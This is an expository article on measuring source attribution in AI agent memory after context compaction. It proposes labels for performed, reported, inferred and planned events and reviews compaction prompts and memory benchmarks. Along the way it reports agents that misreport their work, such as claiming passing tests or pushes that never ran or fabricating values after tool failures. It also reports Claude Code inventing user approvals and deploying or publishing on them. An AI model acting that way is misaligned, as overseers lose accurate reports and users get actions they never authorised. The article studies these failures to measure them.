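# Measuring Source Attribution Accuracy in Agent Memory After Compaction

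## Compaction and the sources of an agent's memories

Source attribution is the judgement of whether a remembered event is something a person did, heard about, worked out or only meant to do. Psychologists have studied how people make this judgement, and how they get it wrong, since at least 1981. The problem now arises for AI agents too. When an agent works for hours on one task, compaction replaces the original record of its earlier work with a summary, which may keep an event but omit how the agent came to know of it. Measuring source attribution accuracy after compaction means finding out how often this happens and which source the agent then attributes the event to.

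An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to run commands, read and edit files, and query other programs. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a session as alternating turns, in which the user sends a request and the agent then produces messages, tool calls and tool results until it hands control back. The trace is the full record of the session, including the model's written reasoning. The model has no other memory of the session, so the software around it supplies the accumulated trace again as input at each step.

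That input is limited by the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used models with windows of between 400,000 and about a million tokens, and a single run on its longer benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. Long traces are also worth shortening because they cost more to process and because, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the quality of a model's responses falls as a conversation grows.

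### From the trigger to the second summary

Compaction replaces older parts of a trace with a shorter text from which the agent continues. Some methods only delete or select text, for example by clearing old tool outputs or keeping the messages scored as most important. Most widely used coding agents instead have a model, called the compressor, write a summary. By default, the compressor is usually the same model that does the task. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is a useful example because its source code is public.

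Agent software usually compacts at 90 to 95 percent of the context window, according to Salle and colleagues. In *Codex compression/compaction*, sam-saffron-jarvis (2026) reports from reading the source code that Codex's threshold is 90 percent and that users can lower it but not raise it. Codex checks the token count before it processes a new user request and also mid-task, when the model has just responded and still has tools to call. Compacting mid-task is more of a problem for source memory because the agent may have just edited a file and not yet tested the edit, so the trace contains many intentions it has not yet carried out.

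Codex then appends a prompt to the history as a final user message. The prompt, which Yang and colleagues reproduce in full, instructs the model to write a concise "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The summary should cover "current progress and key decisions made"; important context, including constraints and user preferences; what remains to be done, as clear next steps; and any critical data or references.

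All of this goes into one text, and the prompt doesn't require the compressor to mark how the agent knows each item. "Progress" can include both a command the agent ran and a result the user mentioned. A "decision" may be a conclusion, an intention or a change already in the code. Next steps have their own item, which gives the compressor a place for plans, but the prompt doesn't forbid describing a half-finished step as progress. The default prompt in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation is even less specific, listing "the state, next steps, learnings etc." in a single phrase.

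Codex's first prompt, the July 2025 version in *SUMMARY.md* (aibrahim-oai, 2025), was somewhat better in this respect. It had one item for the user's instructions and design decisions and a separate one for the agent's main actions. Neither item had an obvious place for a fact the user reported or a guess the agent made.

The model's reply becomes the summary, and Codex puts a fixed preface in front of it. The preface attributes the summary to "another language model" that had started on the problem, and instructs the agent to build on the existing work and "avoid duplicating work". Codex then replaces the old history. According to sam-saffron-jarvis, the new history consists of the most recent user messages, word for word, up to 20,000 tokens, followed by the summary, which Codex stores as a message with the user role. The agent's own messages, tool calls and tool outputs are no longer in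 the context. *Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025), an earlier comparison of four coding agents, describes the same structure for Codex.

As a result, the agent reads about its own actions in a user-role message, with a preface that credits them to a different model. The user's statements, if they are recent enough, are kept word for word. Codex therefore preserves good evidence of what the user reported but almost none of what the agent did. Anthropic, by contrast, lets developers keep the last few turns of the conversation word for word, including the agent's, and summarise only what came before.

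The agent continues from the new history until the token count triggers compaction again, this time with the old summary as part of the input. Codex leaves earlier summaries out when it collects the user messages to keep, so information in the first summary survives only if the second one repeats it. A source that the first summary omits is missing for every later compressor, and an error in the first summary appears in the second compressor's input like any other fact about the session. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average when the threshold was 160,000 tokens. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

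Rewriting the summary at every compaction is a design choice. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), looks for an existing summary and condenses only what came after it, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. An early mistake in the summary persists, but later compactions do not reword it. Inspect also stores the complete history and changes only what the model sees. Scoring an agent's memory requires this history because it shows what really happened.

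In the version of Codex that sam-saffron-jarvis read, the steps above run on the user's machine only for models from other providers. For OpenAI's own models, Codex sends the history to a server, which returns an encrypted item. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes that item as opaque and not meant for human readers. A sample response in OpenAI's interface description, copied in MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::responses compact*, contains the opening words of the Codex prompt. This suggests, but does not prove, that the server does something similar. Where the summary is encrypted, a tester cannot read its entries (the separate statements that make it up) and has to question the agent instead.

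### Why a summary makes the source hard to judge

The loss has a close parallel in human memory. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out a framework for how people attribute their memories to sources, and psychologists still use it. Its central proposal, as Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, summarise it, is that memories carry no label or tag that gives their source. People infer the source from the features of the memory. The framework names four groups of features:

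- contextual detail, such as where and when something happened
- sensory detail, such as colour or pitch
- semantic content and emotional quality
- traces of cognitive operations, meaning the effort of reasoning about the event or imagining it

Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will tend to conclude that it came from the radio.

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye had described part of this in 1981 as reality monitoring, the judgement of whether a remembered event took place or was only imagined. On average, memories of perceived events contain more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of self-generated ones contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. People weigh these features together or compare the memory with earlier ones of a known kind, but the features can mislead either way. Garrison and colleagues cite a finding that people who imagined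 words in a particular speaker's voice were more likely to claim later that they had heard that speaker say them. An encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring* gives the everyday example of a person who cannot tell whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

When a memory's features give little indication of its source, people rely on other evidence. They can check the memory against what they know or against physical evidence, such as a train ticket, or they can pick the source that seems most plausible given the content. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who concludes that a statement came from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Guessing from plausibility works only when events follow the usual pattern.

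An agent with its full trace can identify the source of a memory more easily than a person can, because the trace labels some sources. Each message has a role that identifies it as the user's, the model's or a tool's, and each tool output is tied to the call that produced it. An agent can therefore check whether it ran a command by looking for the call. But no label separates the model's conclusions from its plans. Both appear in the model's own text, and only wording such as "the cause must be" or "next I will" distinguishes them.

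A rewritten summary can remove both the labels and most of the features. Contextual detail is lost when the compressor merges messages from different points in the session into one sentence, which loses their order. An agent's closest equivalent to sensory detail is raw tool output, with its file names, error messages and exit codes, and "tests failed" contains none of it. An agent's cognitive operations are its written reasoning, including the alternatives it considered and the words "probably" and "if". A compressor instructed to be concise is likely to cut these because they take up space and add nothing to a list of results. What remains is mostly semantic content, which people use to judge plausibility, and an agent with nothing else to go on may do the same.

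For an agent, the counterpart of the train ticket is the workspace, because files survive compaction and the agent can read them again. But a file shows the result of an edit without showing who made it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had just completed a fix when a compaction step dropped the record of the edit and kept an older analysis of the unrepaired code. The agent reread the file, found code it had no record of writing, concluded that the issue had "already been fixed", and repeated this until the session ended. It was right that the code was fixed but attributed the fix to the wrong source. The compaction method in this case selected messages and wrote no summary, and a single example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

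### A worked example

The sources that matter most for an agent fall into four kinds: events that it performed, events that someone reported to it, events that it inferred, and events that it only planned. A short invented session contains all of them. A user asks an agent to repair a web service and mentions that a backup of the database already exists. The agent runs the test suite and sees two failures. It concludes that a time-zone setting is the cause and edits the setting. It plans to rerun the tests and then deploy the service. At this point the context window is nearly full and compaction begins. The compressor writes:

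"Backup taken, time-zone bug fixed, tests pass, ready to deploy."

| Event in the trace | Source | Words in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions that a backup exists | reported | "Backup taken" |
| The agent runs the tests; two fail | performed | none |
| The agent concludes that the time-zone setting is the cause | inferred | "time-zone bug" |
| The agent edits the setting | performed | "fixed" |
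| The agent intends to rerun the tests | planned | "tests pass" |
| The agent intends to deploy afterwards | planned | "ready to deploy" |

"Backup taken" may well be true, but it omits who took the backup. It could describe a backup that the agent made, checked, or only heard about, and the trace supports only the last of these. An agent that believes it made the backup itself has no reason to check that the file exists before changing the live database. In Codex, the user's original message might still be in the context, and the agent could use it to identify the source of the claim. A method that replaces the whole history would remove that message.

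"Time-zone bug fixed" combines an inference with an action. The agent did make the edit, but it had only hypothesized that the setting caused the failures, and "bug" presents that hypothesis as a fact about the code. "Fixed" also implies that the edit worked, though the agent did not yet know whether it had.

"Tests pass" is false. The only test run in the trace ended with two failures, which the summary omits. The agent planned to rerun the tests, and the compressor reported the hoped-for result as if the rerun had already happened. "Ready to deploy" relies on that result. The agent meant to deploy after the rerun, but the summary omits both the rerun and the condition.

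These two faults need different tests. After reading the entry about the backup, the agent still has a record of the event but can no longer identify where the information came from, so item memory is intact and source memory is damaged. A test that only checks whether the summary contains the right facts would miss this error. The entry about the tests describes an event that never occurred, so it has no correct source. If the agent later says that it ran the tests and they passed, the error came from the compressor, because the agent has reported the summary accurately.

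A version that keeps the sources is easy to write: "User reports a backup, unchecked. Two tests failed. Suspected cause: time-zone setting, now edited. Still to do: rerun tests, deploy." It has twenty words where the original has ten. The extra words matter little in one entry, but they add up in a summary with hundreds of entries, and the compressor is instructed to be brief.

The rest of the Codex procedure would make the problem worse in this session. The preface tells the agent to avoid duplicating work, and an agent that believes the tests have passed would count a rerun as duplicate work. If the agent goes on to other tasks and the window fills again, the next compressor's input will contain "tests pass" but no record of the two failures. The compressor could reasonably write that testing had confirmed the fix.

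## Performed, reported, inferred and planned events

To score an agent's answer about a source, a tester needs a correct answer to compare it with. Two annotators who read the same trace should reach that answer independently, so the rule for each label must be based on something in the trace rather than on what the agent probably knew.

Annotators can disagree before they choose any label, because one line of a log often contains several events. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record and check what agents do, treats a tool call and the tool's output as separate units. The call is an event with an actor and a time, and the output is content that a reader can compare with other content. In the worked example, the single row "the agent runs the tests; two fail" describes two events, because the agent performed the test run and the test tool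 reported the failures. Annotators therefore split each entry into single claims and label each one.

### The evidence for each label

| Label | Definition | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Performed | The agent itself carried out the action | A tool call that does what the claim describes, with a result showing that it ran |
| Reported | The content reached the agent from outside | The user message, tool output or other agent's message that contains it |
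| Inferred | The agent was the first to state the content | The reasoning or message where it first appears, and no earlier outside statement |
| Planned | The agent intended an action and had not carried it out | A statement of the intention, and no later call that fulfils it |

For a claim about the agent's own action, annotators first look for a call and, if there is none, for an intention. For any other claim, they first look for an outside statement and then for the agent's own text. A claim that appears nowhere in the trace has no source, and a tester can treat it like a lure.

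The label "performed" requires a call because an agent's statement that it did something is weak evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with the logs of the same sessions. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but every command it had executed was a text search over the test files. In another, it claimed to have pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log ended at a command that only lists changes. Annotators therefore have to check that the call carries out the specific action the agent claims. Telling the user something needs no separate call, because the agent's message is itself the action.

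"Inferred" covers sound inferences, poor inferences and fabrications. We group them because annotators would rarely agree on whether a statement is a conclusion or a guess, but they can agree on who stated it first.

The evidence for "inferred" and "planned" is weaker than for "performed" and "reported". Wang and colleagues distinguish between links recorded by the software, links assigned afterwards by a judge, and links declared by the agent itself. They rate the last kind as the weakest because a model may cite a passage it did not use. The agent's reasoning text shows that the agent stated a conclusion or a plan, but not what led to it.

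That reasoning may also be missing. A post in the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* quotes the model providers' documentation. OpenAI's describes reasoning tokens as discarded while inputs and outputs carry over. Anthropic's earlier Opus and Sonnet models and all its Haiku models drop reasoning from previous turns, whereas Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later versions keep it by default. Where reasoning is dropped between turns, the compressor never receives it, and the only wording that marked a hypothesis as uncertain can be lost before compaction starts. A tester has to save the reasoning as the model writes it or apply the "inferred" and "planned" labels only to conclusions and plans in the visible messages.

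Annotators should write the step number beside each label, so that any disagreement is about a particular step. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system with a similar requirement. The system stores word-for-word evidence, search cues and factual claims as different types, and every claim must name the passages that support it. Jin and colleagues took the idea from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's framework.

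Some evidence suggests that this kind of labelling is reliable. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) used language models to label 300 summary entries by whether a tool output or the previous summary established them. Two independent rounds agreed on 98.7 percent of entries, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators were models following a written protocol, so both rounds could have made the same mistakes. They also chose between only two labels, so agreement on a four-label scheme needs to be measured separately.

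Wang and colleagues propose four different classes for records in an agent's memory: raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories. Raw observations and extracted facts usually both count as "reported", and differ in how much processing they have had. "Revised" describes a record's history and could apply to a record from any source. The scheme has no class for actions the agent performed or for actions it only planned, the two an agent most needs to tell apart before it repeats or skips a step.

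### Reports from users, tools and other agents

A "reported" label should also identify the reporter as the user, a tool or another agent, because each has a different authority. For example, a user can approve a deployment but a tool cannot. A user may also misremember whether a file exists, which a tool can check. An entry that keeps the "reported" label but confuses the user with a tool can therefore cause as much trouble as one that loses the source.

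Some compaction prompts already require source attribution. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, marks user messages with the sender's identity where it is known. Under its prompt, which Min and Chen reproduce, the compressor must preserve attribution for facts, preferences, instructions and decisions, and never transfer them to another sender. Messages without a known sender stay unattributed. Annotators can adopt the same rule and write "reporter unknown" where the trace doesn't show who reported an event.

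**A tool output that quotes a person.** An agent opens a support ticket in which an engineer, Maria, has written that the backup is finished. The label is "reported, by a tool", with Maria as the quoted speaker. The tool output shows that the ticket contains those words, but Maria is the only source for the claim that the backup is finished. If the label left out the tool, the statement would look like a message from Maria to the agent. Her claim would look like a tool's measurement if the label left her out. This matters most when the quoted text is an instruction or approval, because a web page containing the words "the user approves" is not an approval from the user.

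The quoted name can be wrong. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested software that transcribes meetings and identifies the speakers. They point out that a misattributed word can attach a fact or a commitment to the wrong person, while a missing word only leaves a gap. Their error rate counts both wrong words and wrong speakers, with each person keeping one identity across meetings. The best system averaged 47 percent over three sets of recordings, two of them noisy or recorded from a distance. If Maria's statement came from such a transcript, the annotator can record only that the transcript named her.

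A subagent is another run of a model to which the main agent hands part of a task. For the main agent, the delegation is labeled performed and the subagent's work is labeled reported, because the main agent usually receives a closing message and not the individual calls. A tester who also has the subagent's trace can apply the four labels again from the subagent's point of view, but the main agent's label for the work stays the same.

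This ruling matters in practice because an agent that wrongly remembers doing the work itself has less reason to check the result, as with the backup in the worked example. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how agent software launches commands and found that a process started by a Claude Code subagent in background mode ended when the subagent returned. A subagent could therefore truthfully report that a server was running, and the server could be gone by the time the main agent acted on the report.

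### Actions that fail or change nothing

A failed call needs two labels, "performed" for the agent's attempt and "reported" for the failure the tool returned, because a summary can omit either one. "Deployed the service" omits the error, and "the service is not deployed" omits the attempt, which may have left files half-written. If the user refuses permission before the command runs, the deployment remains a plan.

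Failed tool calls also produce claims that look like tool reports. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. A made-up value gets the label "inferred", because the agent stated it first. If the agent later attributes it to the tool, it makes a source error. If the tool did return a value for the same quantity and the agent copied it wrongly, the label is "reported, by a tool", and the error is in the content.

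**A tool can return "success" when nothing has changed.** Many command-line programs ask for confirmation before they act. Agent software often closes the program's input, so no answer arrives, and some programs then skip the action but still return status 0, the conventional code for success. Yang, Yang and colleagues ran 156 such commands with closed input, and 18 (11.5 percent) returned status 0 without doing what was asked. One of these was a delete command that left the files in place.

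The three claims here need different labels. The agent performed the command, and the tool reported that the command succeeded. "The files are gone" is inferred from the status code, unless the agent checked the directory afterwards or the output stated that the files were gone. These labels stay the same even if someone later finds that the files are still there. The source is therefore easier to score than the truth, because annotators can determine the source from the trace, while the truth may depend on a directory they can no longer inspect.

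*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates desktop and web software and applies a similar distinction during compaction. The compressor is instructed to separate actions the agent issued, effects it observed, and claims of completion that remain unresolved. The distinction matters because a statement such as "Exported the report" could rest on any of three kinds of evidence: the export command, which is evidence of an attempt; a file on disk, which is evidence that an output exists; or a check of the opened file, which shows whether the contents are right.

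A tool can also return a wrong value that looks normal. The label is still "reported, by a tool", and the agent may have no reason to doubt the value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) covers 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials where the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent where it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where there were none, so some of the 58.8 percent may be false alarms that coincided with real failures.

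### Labels that change over time

If an agent plans at step 40 to deploy and does so at step 55, the annotator records one action with two labels, "planned at 40, performed at 55". By default, the correct label is the one that holds at compaction. A summary that lists the deployment as a next step is therefore correct if written between steps 40 and 55, but wrong if written later. Probes also need to specify a time, as in "Had you deployed when the summary was written?", because "Did you plan to deploy or did you deploy?" has two correct answers.

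The call has to match the plan. If the agent planned to deploy to the live server but deployed to a test server, the plan is still open. The compaction prompt in *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) has a comparable safeguard. The model may propose closing a task only if it cites the steps that show the task was carried out, and the software then files the task as "claimed-resolved (unverified)". This label keeps the change from planned to performed separate from any check that the work succeeded.

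**An inference later confirmed.** The annotator again keeps both labels with their times, as in "inferred at 12, reported by a tool at 20", but only if the later output contains the conclusion itself. In the worked example, suppose the agent reruns the tests after editing the time-zone setting and they pass. The tool has reported that the tests pass, but not that the time-zone setting was the cause, since the edit might have worked for another reason or the failures might be intermittent. The claim about the cause is now better supported, but it is still an inference.

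In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "premature commitment" for treating an open hypothesis as settled, one of six kinds of compaction error they annotated in failed runs. They had twelve models summarise half-finished tasks and let a fixed agent continue from each summary. Premature commitment appeared in 56.7 percent of the runs that failed early and in 46.0 percent of those that ran out of steps. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't give the overall rate or prove that the error caused the failures. Premature commitment is the category closest to a change of source, since the other five mainly concern lost or distorted content.

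### Entries that the compressor inherits or adds

When a compressor inherits an entry from an earlier summary, it has only that summary to work from and, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, can only discard more information. The correct label for the entry is therefore the one that the original event has in the full trace, with a note that the entry came through a summary.

The alternative is to count the earlier summary as a source. Min and Chen do this because their method has to decide during the run which entries to delete, and by then the original history is gone. In scoring, however, an invented entry would then count as sourced once it survived one compaction. In their results, the share of entries without a source fell from 29.2 percent in first summaries to 12.6 percent in third and later ones, partly because earlier summaries counted as sources for later ones.

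Min and Chen describe a task in which the user asks the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The compressor inferred that the next step was to send the friend the list of films, and wrote that down. The agent then sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for, although nobody had planned this before compaction.

Such a claim has no source in the trace, so annotators mark it "added by the compressor". They shouldn't label it "inferred", even when the compressor is the same model as the agent, because the agent never reached that conclusion while working. The "tests pass" entry in the worked example also belongs in this category. How an agent should answer when it reads such an entry is a separate problem, since the summary is its only record of the event.

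Min and Chen's counts can't show how often compressors do this. In their analysis of OpenClaw summaries, 67.7 percent of open to-do items and 86.1 percent of pending user requests had no source. But they didn't count the agent's own plans as sources, or the task instruction, because it stays visible to the agent. Under the four labels, a pending request that restates the instruction would be correctly recorded as "reported, by the user", and a to-do item that the agent intended would be correctly recorded as "planned". The automatic judge also missed about a third of the entries that did have a source, so the percentages are upper limits even on Min and Chen's own definition.

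### Source, truth, confidence and completeness

An entry can go wrong in four ways that annotators should score separately. Source concerns how the content entered the trace. Truth concerns whether the content is correct once any words about its origin are removed. Confidence is how certain the entry sounds compared with the original, and completeness is whether it omits something that changes its meaning. Variations on the worked example show how they come apart:

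| Entry and situation | Right on | Wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| "User reports a backup." The user did say so, but the backup job had failed. | Source | Truth |
| "A backup exists; the agent made it." There is a backup, made by the user. | Truth | Source |
| "The agent is certain that the time-zone setting is the cause." It had written "probably". | Source | Confidence |
| "The agent ran the tests." It did, and two of them failed. | Source, truth | Completeness |

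Having a source is often a poor reason to believe an entry. In Min and Chen's sample, entries with a source were correct about as often as entries without one. Source and truth are still easy to confuse, because a source seems like a reason to believe something. Wang and colleagues distinguish derivation from support. A claim derives from a passage if someone produced it by transforming the passage, for example by summarising it. The passage supports the claim only if it gives good reason to accept it. The source label records derivation, so a badly summarised passage is still the source of the resulting claim, even though it doesn't support it.

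Wang and colleagues also discuss two cases where they say annotators disagree most often. In one, a tool output changes the agent's decision without justifying its final claim. In the other, a false memory triggers an action. Both are easier to label when the annotator doesn't look for a single answer. In the second case, the annotator can record that the memory was false, that it triggered the action, and that the agent performed the action. Support is also harder to label consistently, because annotators have to agree in advance on how strong the evidence must be.

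Confidence and source can likewise change independently. For example, a note can keep the words "the user says" and still turn a passing opinion into a rule. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies personal agents that write notes in one chat and read them in the next. Its annotations record separately whether a note drops the source of a user's claim and whether it presents the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a reusable procedure. In 38.8 percent of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

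### An instruction the user never gave

Most real cases involve several of these errors at once, but *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes one in which the source error occurs almost alone. Gareth Dwyer, a programmer, had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview an article and list its five worst typos. The agent listed five, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

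The agent's item memory was intact, since it correctly identified a sentence that existed, but it was wrong about who had written it. By the rules above, "the typos are intentional" is a bad inference, and "please deploy" states a plan that the agent then performed. Attributing both to the user changed their authority, because a user may decide to publish a draft with typos and an agent asked only for a list may not. Dwyer's account doesn't involve compaction, so this kind of source error can occur without a summary.

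Dwyer's other example did less harm. The agent had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then wrote the reply itself as if it were Dwyer, thanking the agent and saying that Dwyer would check the missing routes by hand.

By April, Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) included cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to shut down a rented graphics processor and then claimed that the user had given it. Dwyer argued that the problem is distinct from hallucination and from giving an agent too many permissions. He thought the harness, the software around the model, was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. That would explain the model's confidence, because its input would have shown the user as the author.

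Readers doubted this, and Dwyer added their objections to the article. People had reported similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, which a fault confined to Claude Code's software would not explain. The errors also seemed to cluster in conversations nearing the context window's limit. That pattern fits a model losing track of a long input, though it could also fit software that handles long conversations differently.

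The LessWrong discussion contains more cases and the same disagreement. It reports that Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, wrote messages to itself that began with "Human:" and then followed them while monitoring training runs on its own. One commenter suspected a problem with the role tags, the hidden markers that separate the user's text from the model's. A language model can continue any kind of text, including the user's side of a conversation, but the tags normally keep it from writing the user's messages. Another commenter thought that training had taught the model to predict users.

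One excerpt in that discussion counts against the simplest version of Dwyer's explanation. The invented approval appears on screen after the same symbol as the agent's other output, while the user's real reply has a different symbol, so the approval was displayed correctly as the agent's. The text sent to the model could still have carried the wrong role, because software can assemble the display and the model's input separately.

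Checking the raw input to the model at the next step would settle an individual case. If the invented message had the user role there, the software mislabeled it, and if it had the model's own role, the model misread a correct label. Testing models without any agent software would help answer the question more generally. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which six open models (Claude was not included) had to judge whether they had been given a word or had generated it themselves.

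Because of the dispute, annotators applying the rule for "reported" must also check who produced the text. A message's role is good evidence of that but not proof. Codex, for example, stores its own summaries under the user role, and according to Dwyer, Claude Code did something similar by mistake. A tester should therefore keep a separate log of what the user typed.

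## What current memory and compaction tests measure

Most tests of agent memory check whether the agent answers questions correctly, and most tests of compaction check whether it finishes its task. An agent can often do both without knowing how it learned the facts it relies on. A test measures only content, not source memory, if an agent could get full marks by remembering every statement in its history in the right order, without being able to tell which events it performed, heard about, inferred or planned.

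### Questions from four conversation benchmarks

LoCoMo contains ten long two-person conversations, which a memory system reads before it answers questions about them. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a question about which futuristic game a speaker named Nate reported playing. A single message contains the answer. An agent would get it right if its memory held the sentence "Nate played" followed by the game's title, because the name is part of the content. The agent wouldn't need to know whether Nate said this himself or the other speaker mentioned it.

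LongMemEval tests memory of chats between a user and an assistant. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, in which the conversation gives one answer first and a newer one later. The agent has to give the newer answer, so it needs to know which came later but not the source of either.

BEAM's questions are often similar. The version with histories of 100,000 tokens has 400 questions in ten categories, including contradiction resolution and event ordering. In an example from Jin and colleagues, one passage contains a plan for 3 pm and a later passage moves it to 4 pm. The right answer is 4 pm, whether or not the agent knows that this was only a plan. An agent can also pass BEAM's instruction-following questions by following every instruction in its history without checking who gave it, unless some came from a person with no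 right to give them.

MemoryAgentBench splits long texts into pieces and gives them to the agent one turn at a time. One of the abilities it tests is selective forgetting, which requires the agent to drop a fact that later text has replaced. Because all the text reaches the agent as input, the correct source label is always "reported", and a hypothetical agent that doesn't know the label would score just as well.

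Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EMemBench* that these benchmarks give every system the same history, written in advance. None of the plans or actions in it are therefore the tested agent's own, and any assistant messages came from a different model or a person. Even with harder questions, a test on such a history cannot show whether an agent confuses its plans with its actions.

### LoCoMo's adversarial questions

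LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, and 1,540 of them fall into four answerable categories: single-hop, multi-hop, temporal and open-domain. The other 446 are adversarial questions based on a false premise, and the agent should decline to answer them.

Some adversarial questions swap the speakers, for example by asking what Caroline realised after her charity race when it was Melanie who ran it. An agent that remembers the race but not whose it was will answer as if the premise were true. Because each speaker mostly talks about their own life, swapped questions are a partial source test that checks whether the agent can tell two reporters apart. An adversarial question about something nobody mentioned is closer to a lure and tests item memory, so a single score for the whole category mixes source memory with item memory.

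Published comparisons often leave out the adversarial questions. Jin and colleagues report only the four answerable categories, following the protocol of Mem0, an earlier memory system. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on all 1,986 questions but compares its system with others only on the answerable ones. The system got 67.3 percent of those right and 70.9 percent of the full set, which implies about 83 percent on the adversarial questions. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a system that often declines to answer will do well on adversarial questions regardless of what it remembers.

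### MEMIR and the limits of final answers

The memory system MEMIR is the most telling case because Jin and colleagues designed it with source memory in mind, basing it on the source-monitoring framework. They wanted to prevent "provenance-role collapse", in which a memory system merges statements of different origin or counts repeated mentions of one thing as separate things. For each question, MEMIR gives the answering model only claims with their supporting passages and discards any search result that has no linked claim. The model is instructed to reply "insufficient evidence" when the claims don't settle the question.

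Jin and colleagues evaluated this design on BEAM and on LoCoMo's answerable questions. With GPT-4.1-mini as the model, MEMIR averaged 48.3 on BEAM, and the next best system averaged 40.7. MEMIR also had the highest judge scores in three of the four LoCoMo categories. In the fourth, multi-hop questions, it scored 70.2 and the best system scored 74.8. The LoCoMo judge was a language model that compared each answer with a reference answer. It wasn't given the supporting passages, so a correct answer based on the wrong speaker's message would have received full credit.

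The paper describes the gains as especially large on tasks that require source tracking, but none of the fourteen categories tests that ability separately. The paper's opening example is the question "How many screenplays has Joanna written?" The conversation mentions a first screenplay, a later project and a recent work, and a system that treats each mention as a new screenplay will count too many. This is a memory error, but it concerns whether several mentions refer to the same thing, so the imaginary agent could still count the screenplays correctly. MEMIR's results are good evidence that structured records lead to better answers, but they do not show whether the system remembers sources better than competing systems do.

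A right answer can also come from a faulty memory, so Deng and Sinchaisri inspected the text that a memory system adds to the prompt, before the model answers. They used 1,200 queries about facts that had often changed, such as the time of a meeting. When the system didn't link new values to old ones, they found an outdated value in 70.3 percent of prompts, usually beside the current one. Scoring only the answer would miss this error if the model happened to pick the current value.

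Correct links removed the outdated values, but 145 prompts still contained a fact about someone else with the same first name. In 94 of these, the correct fact came first, so the model would probably have answered correctly. Both errors concern what a fact says or whom it is about, not how the agent learned it. The method still works for compaction, because a tester can inspect a summary entry in the same way before asking the agent about it.

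### Tests of compaction

Compaction tests use the histories of working agents, so they contain the actions and plans that the conversation benchmarks lack. For CompAct-Bench, Chen and colleagues chose 200 tasks in web research, software repair and office work that an agent had solved in all three of its trial runs. They interrupted one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and asked twelve models to summarize the history in about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from a summary, with as many actions as the original run had left. It finished 56.7 percent of tasks on average across the twelve models, and 68.5 percent with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the highest score.

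Chen and colleagues also checked the summaries for errors, because task success alone doesn't show what was wrong with a summary. GPT-5.6-Sol first listed what the agent needed to know when it was interrupted, an average of 27.9 items per task, and then checked each summary against the list. About a quarter of the items described progress, such as completed and pending actions. Another 16.5 percent described whether something was confirmed, rejected, hypothetical or unresolved. Together, these make up about two fifths of the items, and they concern distinctions close to those between performed and planned events, or between reported and inferred ones.

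The error labels, which include premature commitment and "progress/state loss", capture part of this. "Progress/state loss" would cover the false "tests pass" in the worked example, but it also covers finished work that the summary leaves out, so its frequency isn't a count of source errors. None of the six labels covers mistakes about who did something, so the entry "Backup taken", which contradicts nothing in the trace, would probably pass.

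One of Chen and colleagues' cases contains an almost pure source error. The agent had to identify a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s, in a town whose history went back to the second half of the nineteenth century. Early on, it added "gold rush town" to a search query, although the question mentions no gold rush. All twelve summaries then presented the gold rush as part of the task, which attributed the agent's guess to the user.

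The original question was still in the context, word for word, so the agent could have noticed the discrepancy. Several continuations still judged schools by the invented gold rush clue, and only about one in six found the right school. The summaries also differed in how certain they made the leading candidate sound, so the invented clue can't explain every failure.

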